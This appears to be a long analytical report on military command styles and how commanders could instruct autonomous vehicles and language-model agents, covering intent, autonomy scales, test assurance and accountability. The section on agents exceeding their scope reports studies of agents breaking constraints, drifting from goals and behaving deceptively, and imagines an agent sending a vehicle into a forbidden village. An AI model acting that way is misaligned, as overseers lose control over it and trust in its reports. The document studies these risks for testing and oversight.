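In the experiment, when the mission changed unexpectedly, subordinates agreed more with their leader if the intent statement gave values for choosing between actions than if it named the preferred actions. Holder says these values concerned matters such as risk and cost. The experiment used a police setting and measured agreement about what to do, so it does not show that units given priorities would fight better. But the advice to state priorities applies fairly easily to software, because an optimiser already needs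 them as weights.

### Confidence and understanding

A subordinate who knows that an order is unclear can ask about it, but Thomas, Pierce and colleagues (2007), in *Interpreting Commander's Intent*, found that people may not know when an order is unclear. They studied a simulated peace-enforcement operation in Singapore in October 2006, which two groups of staff ran in turn. The first group had email, text chat and face-to-face meetings. The second also had video conferences, internet calls and shared maps and documents.

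Three times in each run, participants judged eight statements about the situation and the commander's intent as true or false, and rated their confidence. One false statement was that the task force getting media credit for recapturing a naval facility would suit the commander's intent. The researchers scored the answers for sensitivity, which compares how often a person accepts true statements with how often they accept false ones. A score of zero means the person cannot tell true statements from false ones.

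The first group averaged 1.35 and the second 0.49. For someone with no general tendency to answer "true" or "false", a score of 1.35 means accepting 75 per cent of the true statements and 25 per cent of the false ones, while 0.49 means accepting about 60 and 40 per cent. The second group had the better tools but understood much less, yet the two groups' confidence did not differ significantly.

The extra tools may not have caused this. Two-thirds of the first group had experience of peacekeeping or similar operations, compared with 18 per cent of those in the second group who answered the question. The groups also had different commanders, and the first commander gave one officer the sole job of making sure everyone understood his intent. The confidence ratings are more useful than the comparison of tools, because they suggest a commander can't find misunderstandings by asking people whether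 they are sure.

### Holder's scale for robots

Holder, who worked at the Army Research Laboratory, used research on human intent to describe seven types of behaviour for robots that take spoken orders. The types are arranged mainly by how much a robot has to interpret and how much it needs to know beyond what it has been told.

| Type | Example | What the robot needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic command | Carry this object from one point to another | A list of commands and a map |
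| 2. Ambiguous reference | Go behind the parked car | A way to recognise the car and work out whose "behind" the speaker means |
| 3. Performance condition | Go there undetected | Knowledge of terrain and of who can see what |
| 4. Working out the tasks | Search these buildings for threats | Knowledge of what counts as a threat and where to look |
| 5. Adapting the assignment | Break off to help a casualty | An order of priorities, and signs that the situation has changed |
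| 6. Several humans | Support a whole team | Knowledge of each person's role and of whose input comes first |
| 7. No consistent human input | Choose tasks that serve a mission's end state | The goals of the mission and a model of risks and rewards |

At the lower end, a robot carrying a box can choose a way round obstacles without knowing what the box is for. At the upper end, a robot might have the role of watching a town during a long deployment. It would decide which tasks best served that role, and might learn the normal pattern of traffic and meetings to report changes.

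Holder argues that only types 4 to 7 test intent, because only those types require the robot to act beyond the information in its task. This dividing line is close to the one CERDEC draws between command by plan and command by intent. Even a type 1 robot works out some of its own path, so the scale starts at command by plan and doesn't cover a robot under constant joystick control. The scale is more useful for distinguishing between systems that a manufacturer might describe simply as understanding intent. Holder acknowledges that type 6 doesn't quite fit the sequence, since a robot that can follow only simple orders might still receive them from several people.

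In 2017 Holder did not expect robots to be able to use much unstated knowledge in the near future. People would have to write it down as rules, which might take more work than the robot saved. Language models have made general knowledge much easier to supply, but somebody still has to specify how much risk a particular commander will accept on a given occasion.

### Meeting the objective and missing the purpose

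Shattuck and Woods mention earlier research on nuclear power plants, which found that operators made two kinds of error when events departed from the procedures. Some kept following a rule that no longer suited the situation, and others improvised without the knowledge they needed to reach the goal. The scripted vehicle that drove past a burning depot made the first kind of error. Software under command by intent is less likely to make that error, but it has far more opportunity to improvise badly.

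The depot staff's definition of "secure" required, among other things, recent film of the whole fence and two shut gates. Suppose the convoy arrives to refuel at half past five. The software keeps the gates shut because opening one would break a condition, and the convoy waits outside a depot that meets every condition the staff wrote down. Or suppose fog comes in at three. The position logs show that the vehicles passed every stretch of fence on time with their cameras running, but the cameras would have missed anyone standing there.

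In both cases the software has met the conditions without malfunctioning, so a test that checks only those conditions would pass it. A human guard would open the gate because everyone on the base knows what a fuel depot is for.

Testers therefore have to look at how the software reached its result. Similarly, without the videotapes, Shattuck and Woods would have counted the three officers who stayed in place for the wrong reason as successes. A tester can record every source an agent consulted and every tool it used. The agent's own explanation is weaker evidence, because a language model can produce a plausible account that does not describe what led to the action.

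### Agents that exceed their scope

An agent can also pursue the right purpose by means its commander never authorised. Suppose the depot's agent can send vehicles anywhere on the map, and sends one into the village for a better view of the road. This may well make the depot safer, but the commander told the agent to stay away from the village, or perhaps assumed that this was obvious. Richard and colleagues warn that a system will use whatever authority its tools give it, whether or not a commander has explicitly granted that authority. A vehicle controller that rejects any destination in the village is a much stronger safeguard than a written limit.

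Research on civilian agents gives reason to take the problem seriously. Richard and colleagues cite work by Arike and colleagues (2025) and Hung and colleagues (2026), in which agents gradually drifted from their assigned goals under pressure from their environment, in long contexts or during extended deliberation. They also cite a benchmark by M. Q. Li and colleagues (2026), in which many leading models under pressure to achieve an outcome broke constraints or behaved deceptively over several steps. Newer generations were not reliably safer. Rana and colleagues (2025) changed the goal mid-conversation and found that agents with a high overall success rate could still be slow to adapt or repeat a lot of unnecessary work.

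In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed failures in their own evaluation programmes. Richard and colleagues treat these failures as signs that testing is still largely improvised. The incidents involved cyber capabilities, but the weakness is more general. Developers cannot interpret how their models work internally, so they mostly test them by observing their responses to chosen inputs, and some capabilities and faults emerge only after deployment. An agent built on such a model has the same limitations, and the software around the model may reduce their effects but does not remove them.

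The benchmark results show that capable agents sometimes break the limits set for them. A military customer can't assume that systems built on similar models won't do the same.

These tests are much weaker evidence of how often a military system would fail in the same way. A benchmark may put agents under unusual pressure to expose failures, so its failure rate is a poor forecast for ordinary work. A military system might also have fewer tools and stricter controls, but it would work with incomplete information while an enemy tried to mislead it, which few office tasks involve. Richard and colleagues say that findings from civilian agents remain untested in command and control conditions. This applies to good results as much as bad ones, so an agent that stays within its limits while booking travel may not do so while planning a patrol.

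### Why a successful test may not count for long

In August 2026, Richard and colleagues published their proposal for testing such agents. It starts from the assurance case, which has three parts: a claim about the system, evidence from tests, and an argument that the evidence supports the claim. They think the argument is the weak part for agents. A contractor might show that an agent passed 300 trials and claim that it is safe to use, but someone still has to explain why those trials are evidence of how the agent will behave next month, with different data and other software attached.

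The group examined 26 documents, mainly from the US, Britain and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices. It found that the practices relied on eight assumptions, which fall into four categories.

Testers assume that they can describe a system's possible behaviour well enough for a sample to represent the rest. In one of the paper's examples, an agent proposes to reassign two units. One is a maintenance unit moving between support areas. The other is protecting the main attack force, which would lose that protection an hour before it goes into action. A tester who classes both proposals as "unit reassignment" and checks only the first will miss the dangerous one. The agent can also choose which sensors to consult, so two tests of the same situation may give it different information.

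The second group of assumptions concerns stability. If an agent never leaves its permitted area in 300 independent trials, a tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that it leaves the area less than about 1 per cent of the time. This calculation assumes that the system is the same in every trial and that no trial affects another. An agent that remembers earlier sessions violates both assumptions. Richard and colleagues describe a ship's officer who takes over a watch and inherits an agent's picture of the surrounding sea. The picture mixes observations with the agent's inferences from the previous watch, and the officer cannot tell which are which. Nobody has installed a new version of the software, so nothing prompts a new test.

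The objective may also change. An agent may correctly alter its priorities because of new intelligence, or it may alter them because it has misread the commander's intent, and it may issue exactly the same instruction in either case. Richard and colleagues regard telling the two cases apart as an open problem, and there is no standard measure of drift from a goal.

The remaining assumptions are that parts that work separately will also work together, and that a human operator can supervise the result. In the paper's examples, agents exchange summaries in ordinary language and one agent's output becomes another's input, so a fault can be hard to trace. Delegation between agents also speeds up activity and leaves the operator less time to notice a mistake.

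### Making narrower claims

Since the evidence cannot support a broad claim that an agent is safe, Richard and colleagues suggest making narrower ones. They derive ten: three about specifying the system's behaviour, three about its stability and four about combinations of agents. The depot can illustrate the main ideas:

- The claim covers a defined mission, such as patrolling this depot at night with up to three vehicles. It does not cover daytime use or a fourth vehicle.
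- Testers judge the agent's whole sequence of actions. A patrol that ends with the fence intact still fails if a vehicle went through the village.
- Important limits run as code outside the language model. The vehicle controller rejects a forbidden destination however the agent justifies it.
- Testers repeat the same mission many times and report how much the results vary, instead of publishing a single score.

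Some evidence can come only from use. Richard and colleagues therefore want the system to be introduced in stages and monitored in service, with fresh baselines when its behaviour changes. Test results would expire under set conditions, so the staff might have to repeat the depot tests after adding a new sensor, even if the language model stayed the same. A named owner would be responsible for any remaining uncertainty. The decision to field the system would have to be renewed for as long as anyone used it.

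This is a sensible way to avoid claiming too much, but nobody has tried it yet. The group inferred most of the problems from the properties of agents and from descriptions of test methods, and did no experiments. It used public documents and about a dozen interviews, so classified programmes may already have solved some of the problems. The group also identifies human supervision as an assumption that agents weaken, but leaves it for later research. That is a large gap, because armed forces often promise human oversight as the safeguard against all the other problems.

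### The reply that people misread intent too

Supporters of command by intent can answer that officers matched their commander's intent in only 34 to 53 per cent of cases, and armies still rely on officers. This argument holds only if the software's errors are comparable to those officers make. If they are, it would be unreasonable to reject software for occasional misunderstandings when the alternative is a human who misunderstands more often.

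Nobody knows whether officers or software agents misunderstand intent more often. The 34 per cent figure comes from events that an investigator designed to upset a plan, so it does not measure how often officers misunderstand ordinary orders. The benchmarks for agents use different tasks and standards of success. A fair comparison could reuse the Army experiment by giving an agent and several company commanders the same order and the same two events, and having the battalion commander judge the written responses without knowing who or what produced them.

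Errors can also be correlated, which changes their effect even when they are equally frequent. Suppose four companies guard four depots, and each commander has a 20 per cent chance of misreading the order. If the commanders' errors are independent, there is a 0.16 per cent chance that all four misread it and a 41 per cent chance that none does. If identical software with the same error rate runs all four depots and always reaches the same interpretation at each, the chance that all four are wrong rises to 20 per cent, and the chance that none is wrong rises to 80 per cent.

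Identical software is therefore an advantage when a single failure would ruin the mission, but a serious danger when the commander needs at least one depot to survive. An enemy who discovered how to cause the misreading could also cause it at every depot.

Real cases fall between the two extremes. Company commanders work from the same order, so one ambiguous sentence can mislead them all. Agents vary from run to run, and Richard and colleagues expect two staffs using the same planning system to receive different plans. But agents built on the same model share its weaknesses, so their mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent.

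Misunderstandings are in some ways easier to find and correct in software than in people. Shattuck and Woods recommend checking whether subordinates have understood an intent by asking what they would do in hypothetical situations. A battalion commander might have time to discuss three or four with each officer, while a software agent could answer thousands overnight. Developers can also send a correction to every copy at once, but the change may affect behaviour that testers had already approved and would then have to test again.

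Correcting an error is harder during a mission, because somebody has to notice it and still have a working link to the vehicles. Human subordinates sometimes notice that an order no longer makes sense, though the confidence ratings in Singapore suggest that this is not reliable either. Holder points out that a robot could ask for clarification, but would first have to recognise that it needed to. At the depot, it would be safer for the commander to question the software first. If the staff asked at ten in the evening what it would do when the convoy arrived, and it answered that it would keep the gates shut, they would have more than seven hours to correct it.

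## Whether the three styles are stages or choices

A commander who learns at ten in the evening that the software would lock out the convoy can correct it, or can stop using it for the night and send the vehicles a list of waypoints. If CERDEC's three styles are stages of progress, going back to waypoints is a step backwards that armies should need less often as software improves. If the styles are options, waypoints may be the right way to run that patrol.

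### The case for a sequence

CERDEC's staff had progress in mind when they predicted, at the end of their U.S. Army article, that AI would bring mission command systems to "the highest level of autonomy", allowing decisions at the point of action and leaving the commander less to think about.

The U.S. Army had drafted a similar progression the year before in its *Army RAS Strategy* (2016), on robotic and autonomous systems. It begins with robots on a tether and moves through wireless remote control and semi-autonomous functions to full autonomy. The strategy placed most of the Army's drones and ground robots somewhere between remote control and semi-autonomy, and its timetable ran to 2040. In supply convoys, for example, driverless lorries would at first follow a lorry driven by a soldier. During the 2020s the lead lorry would also become driverless, and in the 2030s machines would take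 over the whole supply effort.

An earlier Pentagon briefing, *Autonomy PSC Roadmap Brief* (Junker, 2011), has a scale that looks much like CERDEC's under other names. The steps are labelled "direct control", "explicitly programmed" and "loosely supervised". Its ideal was a system that understands human intent, so that people only have to define the mission.

Staffing is the strongest practical reason to move up from command by directive. According to the Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2011-2036*, the Air Force needed 1,750 pilots to keep 65 drone patrols airborne around the clock, or about 27 per patrol. General Norton Schwartz, then Air Force chief of staff, warned that the trend could not continue indefinitely. *Commanding the Swarm* (2015), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, makes a similar case for commanding swarms as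 groups and mentions a Harvard swarm of over a thousand simple robots.

These are good reasons to stop flying aircraft by joystick, but weaker reasons to go as far as command by intent. Suppose waypoint software let each pilot supervise four patrols instead of flying one. The Air Force would then need about seven pilots per patrol, 20 fewer than before. If command by intent doubled the number of patrols per pilot to eight, the Air Force would need only three or four fewer pilots per patrol than with waypoint software.

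Some staff would also still be needed whatever the style. Junker distinguished the people a machine serves, who should have to give fewer instructions, from the people who look after it, whose number should ideally be zero. In DARPA's OFFSET trials, one commander could direct a swarm, but other people still had to swap the batteries, and they would have had to even if the software had understood the commander's intent.

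### Scales that rank the same machine differently

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a ten-level scale in 1978 while studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles. In the version engineers usually quote, the computer gives no help at level 1. It lists the options at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3 and recommends one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the human approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the human vetoes it in time. From level 7 it acts without asking. It always reports afterwards at level 7, only if asked at level 8 and only if it chooses to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the human altogether.

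This scale measures who has final authority over a decision, not how large the decision is, so a computer that picks a radio channel and one that plans a campaign could both be at level 7. CERDEC's levels do not cover approval or reporting.

The *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2008) scores a system separately on the complexity of its missions, the difficulty of its environment and its independence from humans, to avoid relying on one measure. A working group led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed it through workshops that began in 2003, with members from the armed services, government laboratories and companies such as Boeing. Its listed contributors include a CERDEC employee, so CERDEC had some contact with a more detailed scheme nine years before it published its own three levels.

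The Department of Defense roadmap of 2011 also has levels, which run from human-operated through human-delegated and human-supervised to fully autonomous. But it first distinguishes automatic systems from autonomous ones. An automatic system follows a path someone gave it and corrects for small disturbances, as an autopilot does in a crosswind. An autonomous system chooses its behaviour to reach a goal a human set. By this definition, a vehicle that plans its own path to a waypoint is already autonomous in that respect, although CERDEC puts it on the middle level.

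The scales can place the same system very differently, as a buried mine shows. It explodes when something presses on it, and no one is consulted or informed. The table compares it with a group of patrol vehicles that receives only an objective and plans everything else, but an officer must approve each plan before the group starts it. The placements follow from the scales' definitions and are not published scores.

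| Scale | Buried mine | Patrol group that needs approval |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | At or near 10 | 5 |
| ALFUS, human independence | High | Moderate |
| ALFUS, mission complexity | Very low | High |
| ALFUS, environment | Low, because the mine senses only pressure | Moderate |
| 2011 roadmap | Automatic | Autonomous |
| CERDEC | Command by plan at most, because a human chose the place and the trigger | Command by intent |

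The mine ranks far above the patrol on Sheridan and Verplank's scale but below it on CERDEC's. If the officer switched off the approval step, the patrol would rise from level 5 to at least level 7 on the first scale without any improvement in its software, while its CERDEC level would stay the same.

Combining the ALFUS scores into one number would hide the difference again. If the mine scored 10 for human independence and 1 on each of the other two scales, it would average 4, the same as a delivery robot that scored 4 on all three. People who buy, test or are near these machines need the separate scores.

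### The Defense Science Board's case against levels

The Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice, wanted to drop levels of autonomy altogether. Its report *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of these levels and concluded that they were not much help to designers. The studies drew attention to the computer and away from how it would work with its operator. They also implied that a vehicle could operate at one level for a whole mission, when in practice it might need close control for one function and little or none for another.

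The Defense Science Board also objected to using levels as a roadmap for development. It thought this had led designers to add individual functions without making the whole system better able to cope with trouble. The plan to patrol the depot with a single vehicle has this weakness. It is efficient, but the vehicle would only just film the whole fence in time, so stopping for a stray dog would make it late. Better optimisation would produce more plans like this unless somebody asked for some slack. The board blamed similar brittleness for rising staff and training costs, and linked more autonomous platforms to deaths from friendly fire.

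The board's survey of existing equipment counts against the idea that forces simply move from one style to the next as technology allows. Automatic take-off and landing, waypoint navigation, path planning and automatic return after a lost radio link were all proven by 2012, but the services used them inconsistently. Most of these belong to command by plan. The board blamed poor design, rushed deployments and operators' lack of trust, none of which better planning software would fix.

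In place of levels, it proposed examining each design from three angles: who benefits, from the sensor operator to the mission commander; how the division of work changes between phases of the mission; and what the design gives up, such as resilience in return for a better result under expected conditions. This is more useful to an engineer than a number from one to ten, but it is harder to summarize, which may be part of the reason people still use levels.

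In *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, Scharre (2015) argues that people's levels of autonomy rarely agree because they use "autonomy" for three different things: the relationship between the human and the machine, the complexity of the machine, and the kind of task it performs. A mine and a toaster are alike in the first two, since both run without human control once started and both depend on a simple mechanical switch. The mine is a weapon because its task is different. A self-driving car has far more complex software than either, but a person still chooses where it goes.

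Scharre therefore considers "full autonomy" a meaningless term unless the speaker names the task. The Army's draft strategy is an unintended example of the problem. Its planners expected convoys to "achieve full autonomy" between 2021 and 2030, but later wrote that the Army would not achieve full autonomy in that period. Both statements can be true if the first is about lorries driving in convoy and the second is about combat vehicles manoeuvring off-road, but readers have to infer this.

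Some of this criticism does not apply to CERDEC's scheme, because its three levels differ mostly in how much a human has to specify. The scheme is a reasonable way to describe an order, but it causes problems when people use it to describe a machine, because one machine can receive several kinds of order at once.

### Three styles in one machine

Suppose a drone circles above the depot to watch the fence and to relay radio messages between the ground vehicles and headquarters. One operator could use a different style for each of its functions:

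| Function | What the operator provides | Style |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Every turn and zoom, by joystick | Command by directive |
| Flight | Four waypoints and a height | Command by plan |
| Radio relay | An objective: keep both vehicles in contact with headquarters | Command by intent |

The relay software chooses frequencies, transmission power and the order of messages without an operator, because radio conditions change too fast for a person to follow and most mistakes are easy to reverse. The operator keeps control of the camera because recognising an intruder takes judgment. A single level for the whole drone would be an average of three unrelated facts.

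The functions can still conflict. If a hill blocks the signal at the third waypoint, the relay software could restore contact by moving the drone, but the operator has fixed the flight path. Somebody has to decide beforehand whether the relay software may change the route. Otherwise the software with the most freedom can fail because of a limit placed on another function.

The style can also change along a chain of command. A brigade commander tells a battalion to keep the depot open. The battalion's staff give a vehicle operator a list of places and times, the vehicle's software works out a path, and a motor controller sets the speed of each wheel many times a second. The wheels are under strict command by directive, even though the order at the top stated only an intent. A style is therefore a property of one instruction from one party to another, and the description "command by intent"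 is incomplete unless it is clear who is instructing whom.

### Switching in the middle of an operation

A draft US concept for joint command from December 2003 treated the older triad of direction, plan and influence as a set of options. Zagurski quotes its claim that the commander "can shift the underlying command methodology" among the three. Networks were supposed to make this possible by letting all commanders see the same information and each other's plans. A commander could then choose a method while his staff developed a course of action, and the others would understand what he was doing.

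Zagurski instead expected confusion if some operations ran by direction and others by plan or influence, because it would be hard to tell which level of command was using which method, and when. He also thought commanders would not stay free to choose for long. A general who can see a tactical detail may have to answer for it, so he will be tempted to take charge of it. His subordinates then get used to waiting for instructions and stop taking initiative. If he is right, tightening control is much easier than loosening it, and a commander who switches often will drift towards direction.

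A similar confusion could arise with software. Suppose the two ground vehicles at the depot are working to an objective when a camera shows someone near the northern fence. The commander takes control of one vehicle with a joystick and follows the intruder. The other vehicle's software detects that nobody is filming the first vehicle's stretch of fence and drives over to cover it, which leaves the southern gate unwatched. When the commander releases the joystick, the first vehicle needs a rule for whether to keep following the intruder or return to its patrol.

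Designers can prevent much of this by telling the planner which vehicles a person is driving, and by fixing in advance what each vehicle does when the person hands back control. The people who supervise the software can lose habits of initiative, as a company of soldiers can, although the software itself has none to lose. An operator who rarely drives by hand may be out of practice when manual control is needed.

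Zagurski wanted planners to drop the idea of switching between styles and accept the advantages of command by influence. But he made an exception for functions such as logistics, which he thought suited command by direction. He was therefore willing to use different styles side by side, as with the drone's camera and radio. His objection applies better to switching a single function from one style to another partway through.

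### Fitting control to the mission

The strongest evidence for treating command approaches as choices comes from research on human organisations. *Agility, Automation, and Autonomy* (Alberts, 2017) summarises the work of two NATO research groups, which described an approach to command by who has the right to make decisions, who interacts with whom, and how widely information spreads. One group, SAS-065, found that real forces had used different approaches in different missions, and even in different phases of the same mission. Its successor, SAS-085, found support for the hypothesis that no single approach is always the most appropriate.

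In *C2 by Design*, Alberts, Conley and colleagues turned this into advice that each operation should have its own approach to command, and that a significant change in circumstances should probably lead to a new one. To follow the advice, a force has to choose a suitable approach, notice when it no longer fits and manage the change to another.

The hardest part may be noticing when the style has changed. Alberts reports that commanders and their staffs usually believe their chosen approach is working as designed, even when the force has slipped into a different one. The OFFSET commanders knew they had ended up directing vehicles one waypoint at a time, but a general at a distant headquarters could believe his drones were working to his intent while an operator steered them by hand.

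Hill and Niemi (2017), in *The Trouble with Mission Command*, offer rules for choosing, chiefly that decisions should go to whoever understands the situation best and can still act in time. High strategic risk, complex problems and a small number of operations favour control by senior commanders, while the need for fast decisions, poor communications and a large number of operations favour delegation. Applied to machines, this would mean close control of one drone near a foreign border, where a mistake could cause a diplomatic crisis, and much looser control of forty supply runs over a jammed network.

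Hill and Niemi also reject the assumption that history favours delegation. The Macedonian phalanx and the Roman maniple worked because the men inside them did not make independent decisions, and they expect autonomous weapons to limit independent decisions in a similar way. If a coordinated group of machines acts faster than a junior officer can think, the officer cannot usefully intervene, and the important decisions move up to the people who set the group's objectives. Using command by intent more for machines could therefore reduce its use for junior officers. McClure had predicted a return to central control for different reasons.

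The NATO work also suggests how the styles could be both stages and choices. SAS-065's *C2 maturity levels* form a ladder, but a force at one level is also equipped for operations that require any lower level. As it climbs, it can still use the simpler approaches. A force would gain capabilities in order, and its commanders would choose among those it had.

A system that works out its own tasks still has to drive between them, so it usually contains a route planner that can accept waypoints from a person. Joystick control, however, needs a fast video link and a trained operator, and an army that stops paying for them will lose the option. The Army's 2016 draft addressed this by calling for optionally manned systems, in which human operators could take on complex and critical tasks until autonomy matured.

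The same research gives some support to people who prefer a sequence. Alberts reports that most of the gain in agility came from being able to use a more networked approach, and little from having more approaches to choose from. Two well-chosen options were almost as good as three or more. If this held for machines, an army might do nearly as well with one fairly autonomous style and a joystick for emergencies as with all three styles. This is only a guess, because a networked headquarters is not the same as command by intent and the experiments did not study ways of instructing robots.

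### American, NATO and Chinese accounts

American official writing has never settled on one view. The 2011 roadmap used levels, and the Defense Science Board rejected them a year later. In March 2015 the Pentagon's working group on autonomy was still presenting the board's alternative to industry. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein 2015) lists it under "setting the stage". Jon Bornstein had earlier helped sponsor ALFUS, a framework of autonomy levels, for the Army, so he had supported both approaches. The Army returned to a progression in its 2016 draft.

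The Pentagon did the same in its next roadmap. Route Fifty's *DOD's roadmap to integrated unmanned systems* (2018) describes a path that begins with safety features such as collision avoidance. Machines then move from supporting single tasks to supporting operations, for example as "robotic wingmen" for piloted aircraft, and finally to near-full autonomy in contested areas. Stages may have returned because planners have to request money for particular years. A plan divided into near-term, mid-term and far-term goals is easier to budget for than advice to divide the work differently for each mission.

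NATO influenced these texts. The Department of Defense cited a 2004 NATO industrial study when it described autonomous systems as goal-directed in unpredictable situations. According to Scharre, later guidance from a group of NATO countries recommended discussing a system's "autonomous functions" instead of calling a whole vehicle autonomous.

Britain went further than the Americans in tying autonomy to intent. Its 2017 doctrine on unmanned aircraft defines an autonomous system as one that can understand higher-level intent and direction, and can decide on a course of action without depending on human control. A system that follows predefined rules is only automated. This distinction is close to CERDEC's distinction between command by plan and command by intent. Hardly any system in service at the time could have met the British definition, and in 2018 a House of Lords committee criticised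 it as out of step with the definitions other governments used. Scharre's simplest definition is much broader. It covers any machine, such as a toaster, that performs a task on its own once someone has activated it.

Chinese official writing has stages too, but they describe whole armed forces. China's 2019 defence white paper describes war as moving towards "informationized" forms, with intelligent warfare on the horizon. The usual sequence runs from mechanisation through informationisation (networks and data) to "intelligentisation" (AI). Since 2020 the leadership has called for the three to develop together, so in China too the stages have partly become parallel goals.

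None of this explains how a Chinese operator should instruct a machine. The People's Liberation Army issued an outline for joint operations on a trial basis in 2020 but did not publish the text. A white paper states policy for foreign and domestic readers, and may have little connection with what units do. A fair comparison is therefore narrow. American planners and Chinese leaders both expect AI to take over more of the work of war, but only the American and British texts define what it would mean for a machine to pursue a goal.

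### What happened to CERDEC's labels

CERDEC's three labels do not seem to have spread far, even inside CERDEC. Bailey's article on CERDEC's planning software, published a few months after the article that introduced the labels, uses none of them. Bailey also rules out autonomy as a substitute for the human commander's intent.

The labels are also missing from the Army's account of its Command of Robotic Systems programme, which CERDEC's successor, the C5ISR Center, was running in 2019. In *Army Futures leveraging mission command for effective Soldier, robot teams*, Lafontaine (2019) writes that the programme was meant to support the Army's next generation of combat vehicles and to help soldiers control several robots without being overwhelmed by their data. The researchers worked through four reconnaissance scenarios with two experienced sergeants from Fort Benning to learn which capabilities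 mattered most.

The programme drew on mission command, and the researchers wanted robots to fit into the cycle of intent, trust and understanding between commanders and their units. This is a looser aim than having a robot work out its own tasks from an objective. Rob Beckinger, a computer scientist on the programme, wanted robots to be "helpers instead of a ball and chain". His colleague Katharine Toth said the software would show soldiers the information they would need to tele-operate a robot, such as terrain, enemy positions and radio coverage.

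## Who answers for what the software decides

In the U.S. Army article, CERDEC promised that the commander "ultimately will make the final decision" about a course of action, but also that the highest level of autonomy would allow "decisions at the point of action". These promises are hard to combine. The software makes decisions at the depot's fence only if the commander doesn't have to approve every one, and in that case some of the final decisions are no longer his.

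### Proposing a plan and carrying it out

Both promises can hold for software that only proposes plans. A commander could give a planning tool nothing but an objective. The tool would work out three courses of action, and no vehicle would move until the commander picked one. CERDEC called this kind of arrangement a "centaur model", in which the machine contributes precision and reliability and the human contributes robustness and flexibility.

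When software also carries out the plan, the promise that a human will decide holds mainly at the start. Suppose the commander approves a patrol plan at ten in the evening, and the software changes the vehicles' tasks 40 times before morning because of mud, fog and flat batteries. If he has to approve every change and each takes him three minutes to understand and approve, he spends two hours on them, and the vehicles stand still whenever he is asleep or the link is down. If he reviews none, by morning the vehicles are following a plan he has never seen.

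CERDEC could reply that a "course of action" means the broad plan, not every adjustment to it. This is reasonable, since a human subordinate doesn't ask permission to drive round a ditch. But somebody has to decide which changes amount to a new course of action. Moving a vehicle from the northern fence to the southern gate may be a detail on a quiet night but a serious decision when someone has just seen movement to the north.

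Choosing from a list also gives the commander less control than it appears to, because the software has already discarded the other options. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026), of the US National Defense University, describe five levels of autonomy. At the second, where software ranks the options, they expect its framing to shape the commander's view before he starts to deliberate. They write that early decision aids for intelligence and surveillance have already had this effect, but give no figures. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* adds the problem of automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's recommendation without checking it, and predicts that junior leaders will do this especially when they are short of time.

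Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, is more hopeful, describing commanders and staffs who spend less time assembling information and more time interpreting it and judging uncertainty. An army could find out which description fits by occasionally slipping a seriously flawed plan into the software's list during exercises. If commanders keep approving such plans, their final decision is only a formality.

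In 2026, the Pentagon gave an assurance much like CERDEC's. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, describes an unpublished targeting doctrine that the US military approved in April. It covers future systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor them, and allows that forces may eventually need completely autonomous ones. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The statements don't contradict each other, because the official was describing current practice and the doctrine a possible future, but the assurance would no longer be true if that future came about.

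### What a human subordinate contributes

Mission command leaves the method to subordinates, so it depends on what they can contribute. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* quotes US Air Force Colonel John Boyd, who compared the German version to a contract. The subordinate agrees to serve the superior's intent through his actions, and the superior agrees to give him wide freedom in how he does so. A person can keep such an agreement, break it or ask to change it.

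Under command by intent, the subordinate needs the judgment to see when an order no longer serves its purpose, and the commander and subordinate have to trust each other. Lieutenants who expect blame for every failed initiative will ask for permission first, even though command by intent is meant to let them act without it.

He also has to be able to question an order. He can tell the colonel that a convoy won't fit through the gate, and the law of armed conflict obliges him to refuse a plainly criminal order. A symbolic planner could report that two of its conditions conflict, but it would reject an order to fire on the village only if somebody had programmed a limit that covered it. A language model might refuse because of its training, but its refusals can vary with the wording of the order.

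Finally, a court can convict and punish a commander but not a robot. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* accepts that people also make mistakes and break laws, and suggests that the public may be irrational to reject robot taxis that have fewer accidents than human drivers. It still defends the demand for accountability, because people need protection from arbitrary acts of the state. The threat of a court martial also gives an officer a reason to check the map twice. Software can't be deterred by punishment, so the people who build, approve and use it need a reason to be careful.

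### Which principles a machine can meet

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) go through the principles of mission command one by one. They want to replace "meaningful human control", a common phrase in debates about autonomous weapons, with "meaningful human command". They use "control" to mean that an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene. Under meaningful human command, the machine acts on its own within the limits of a commander's intent.

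They give three reasons for the change. An enemy can jam the link that continuous control needs, waiting for a human loses much of the machine's speed, and armed forces already assign responsibility through command. They also cite Australian doctrine, which separates what a commander has (responsibility, authority and accountability) from what a commander does (deciding and leading). The distinction helps because a machine could take over some of the deciding while a person kept the responsibility.

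The table compares their ratings with those that Bunker published in 2020 for the Association of the United States Army.

| Principle | What it requires of a subordinate | Can a machine meet it? Bunker | Can a machine meet it? Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | Confidence in both directions, built on shared experience | No | No |
| Shared understanding | The same picture of the problem, the purpose and the risks | Yes and no | Yes, in a functional sense |
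| Commander's intent | Acting on the purpose and the end state | Yes and no | Yes |
| Mission orders | Working from the desired result without a prescribed method | Yes and no | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Acting independently within the intent | Yes and no | Yes, within bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Weighing risks and acting decisively | Yes | Yes |

The higher ratings rely on a fictional scenario. A wounded soldier needs surgery, and enemy air defences keep helicopters away, so the commander sends him to hospital in a driverless vehicle. The vehicle proposes a fast route over open ground, a partly covered one and a slow, well-hidden one. The commander chooses the partly covered route and puts concealment ahead of speed. He tells the vehicle to notify him, with a recommendation, if leaving the route would add more than 5 per cent to the travel time.

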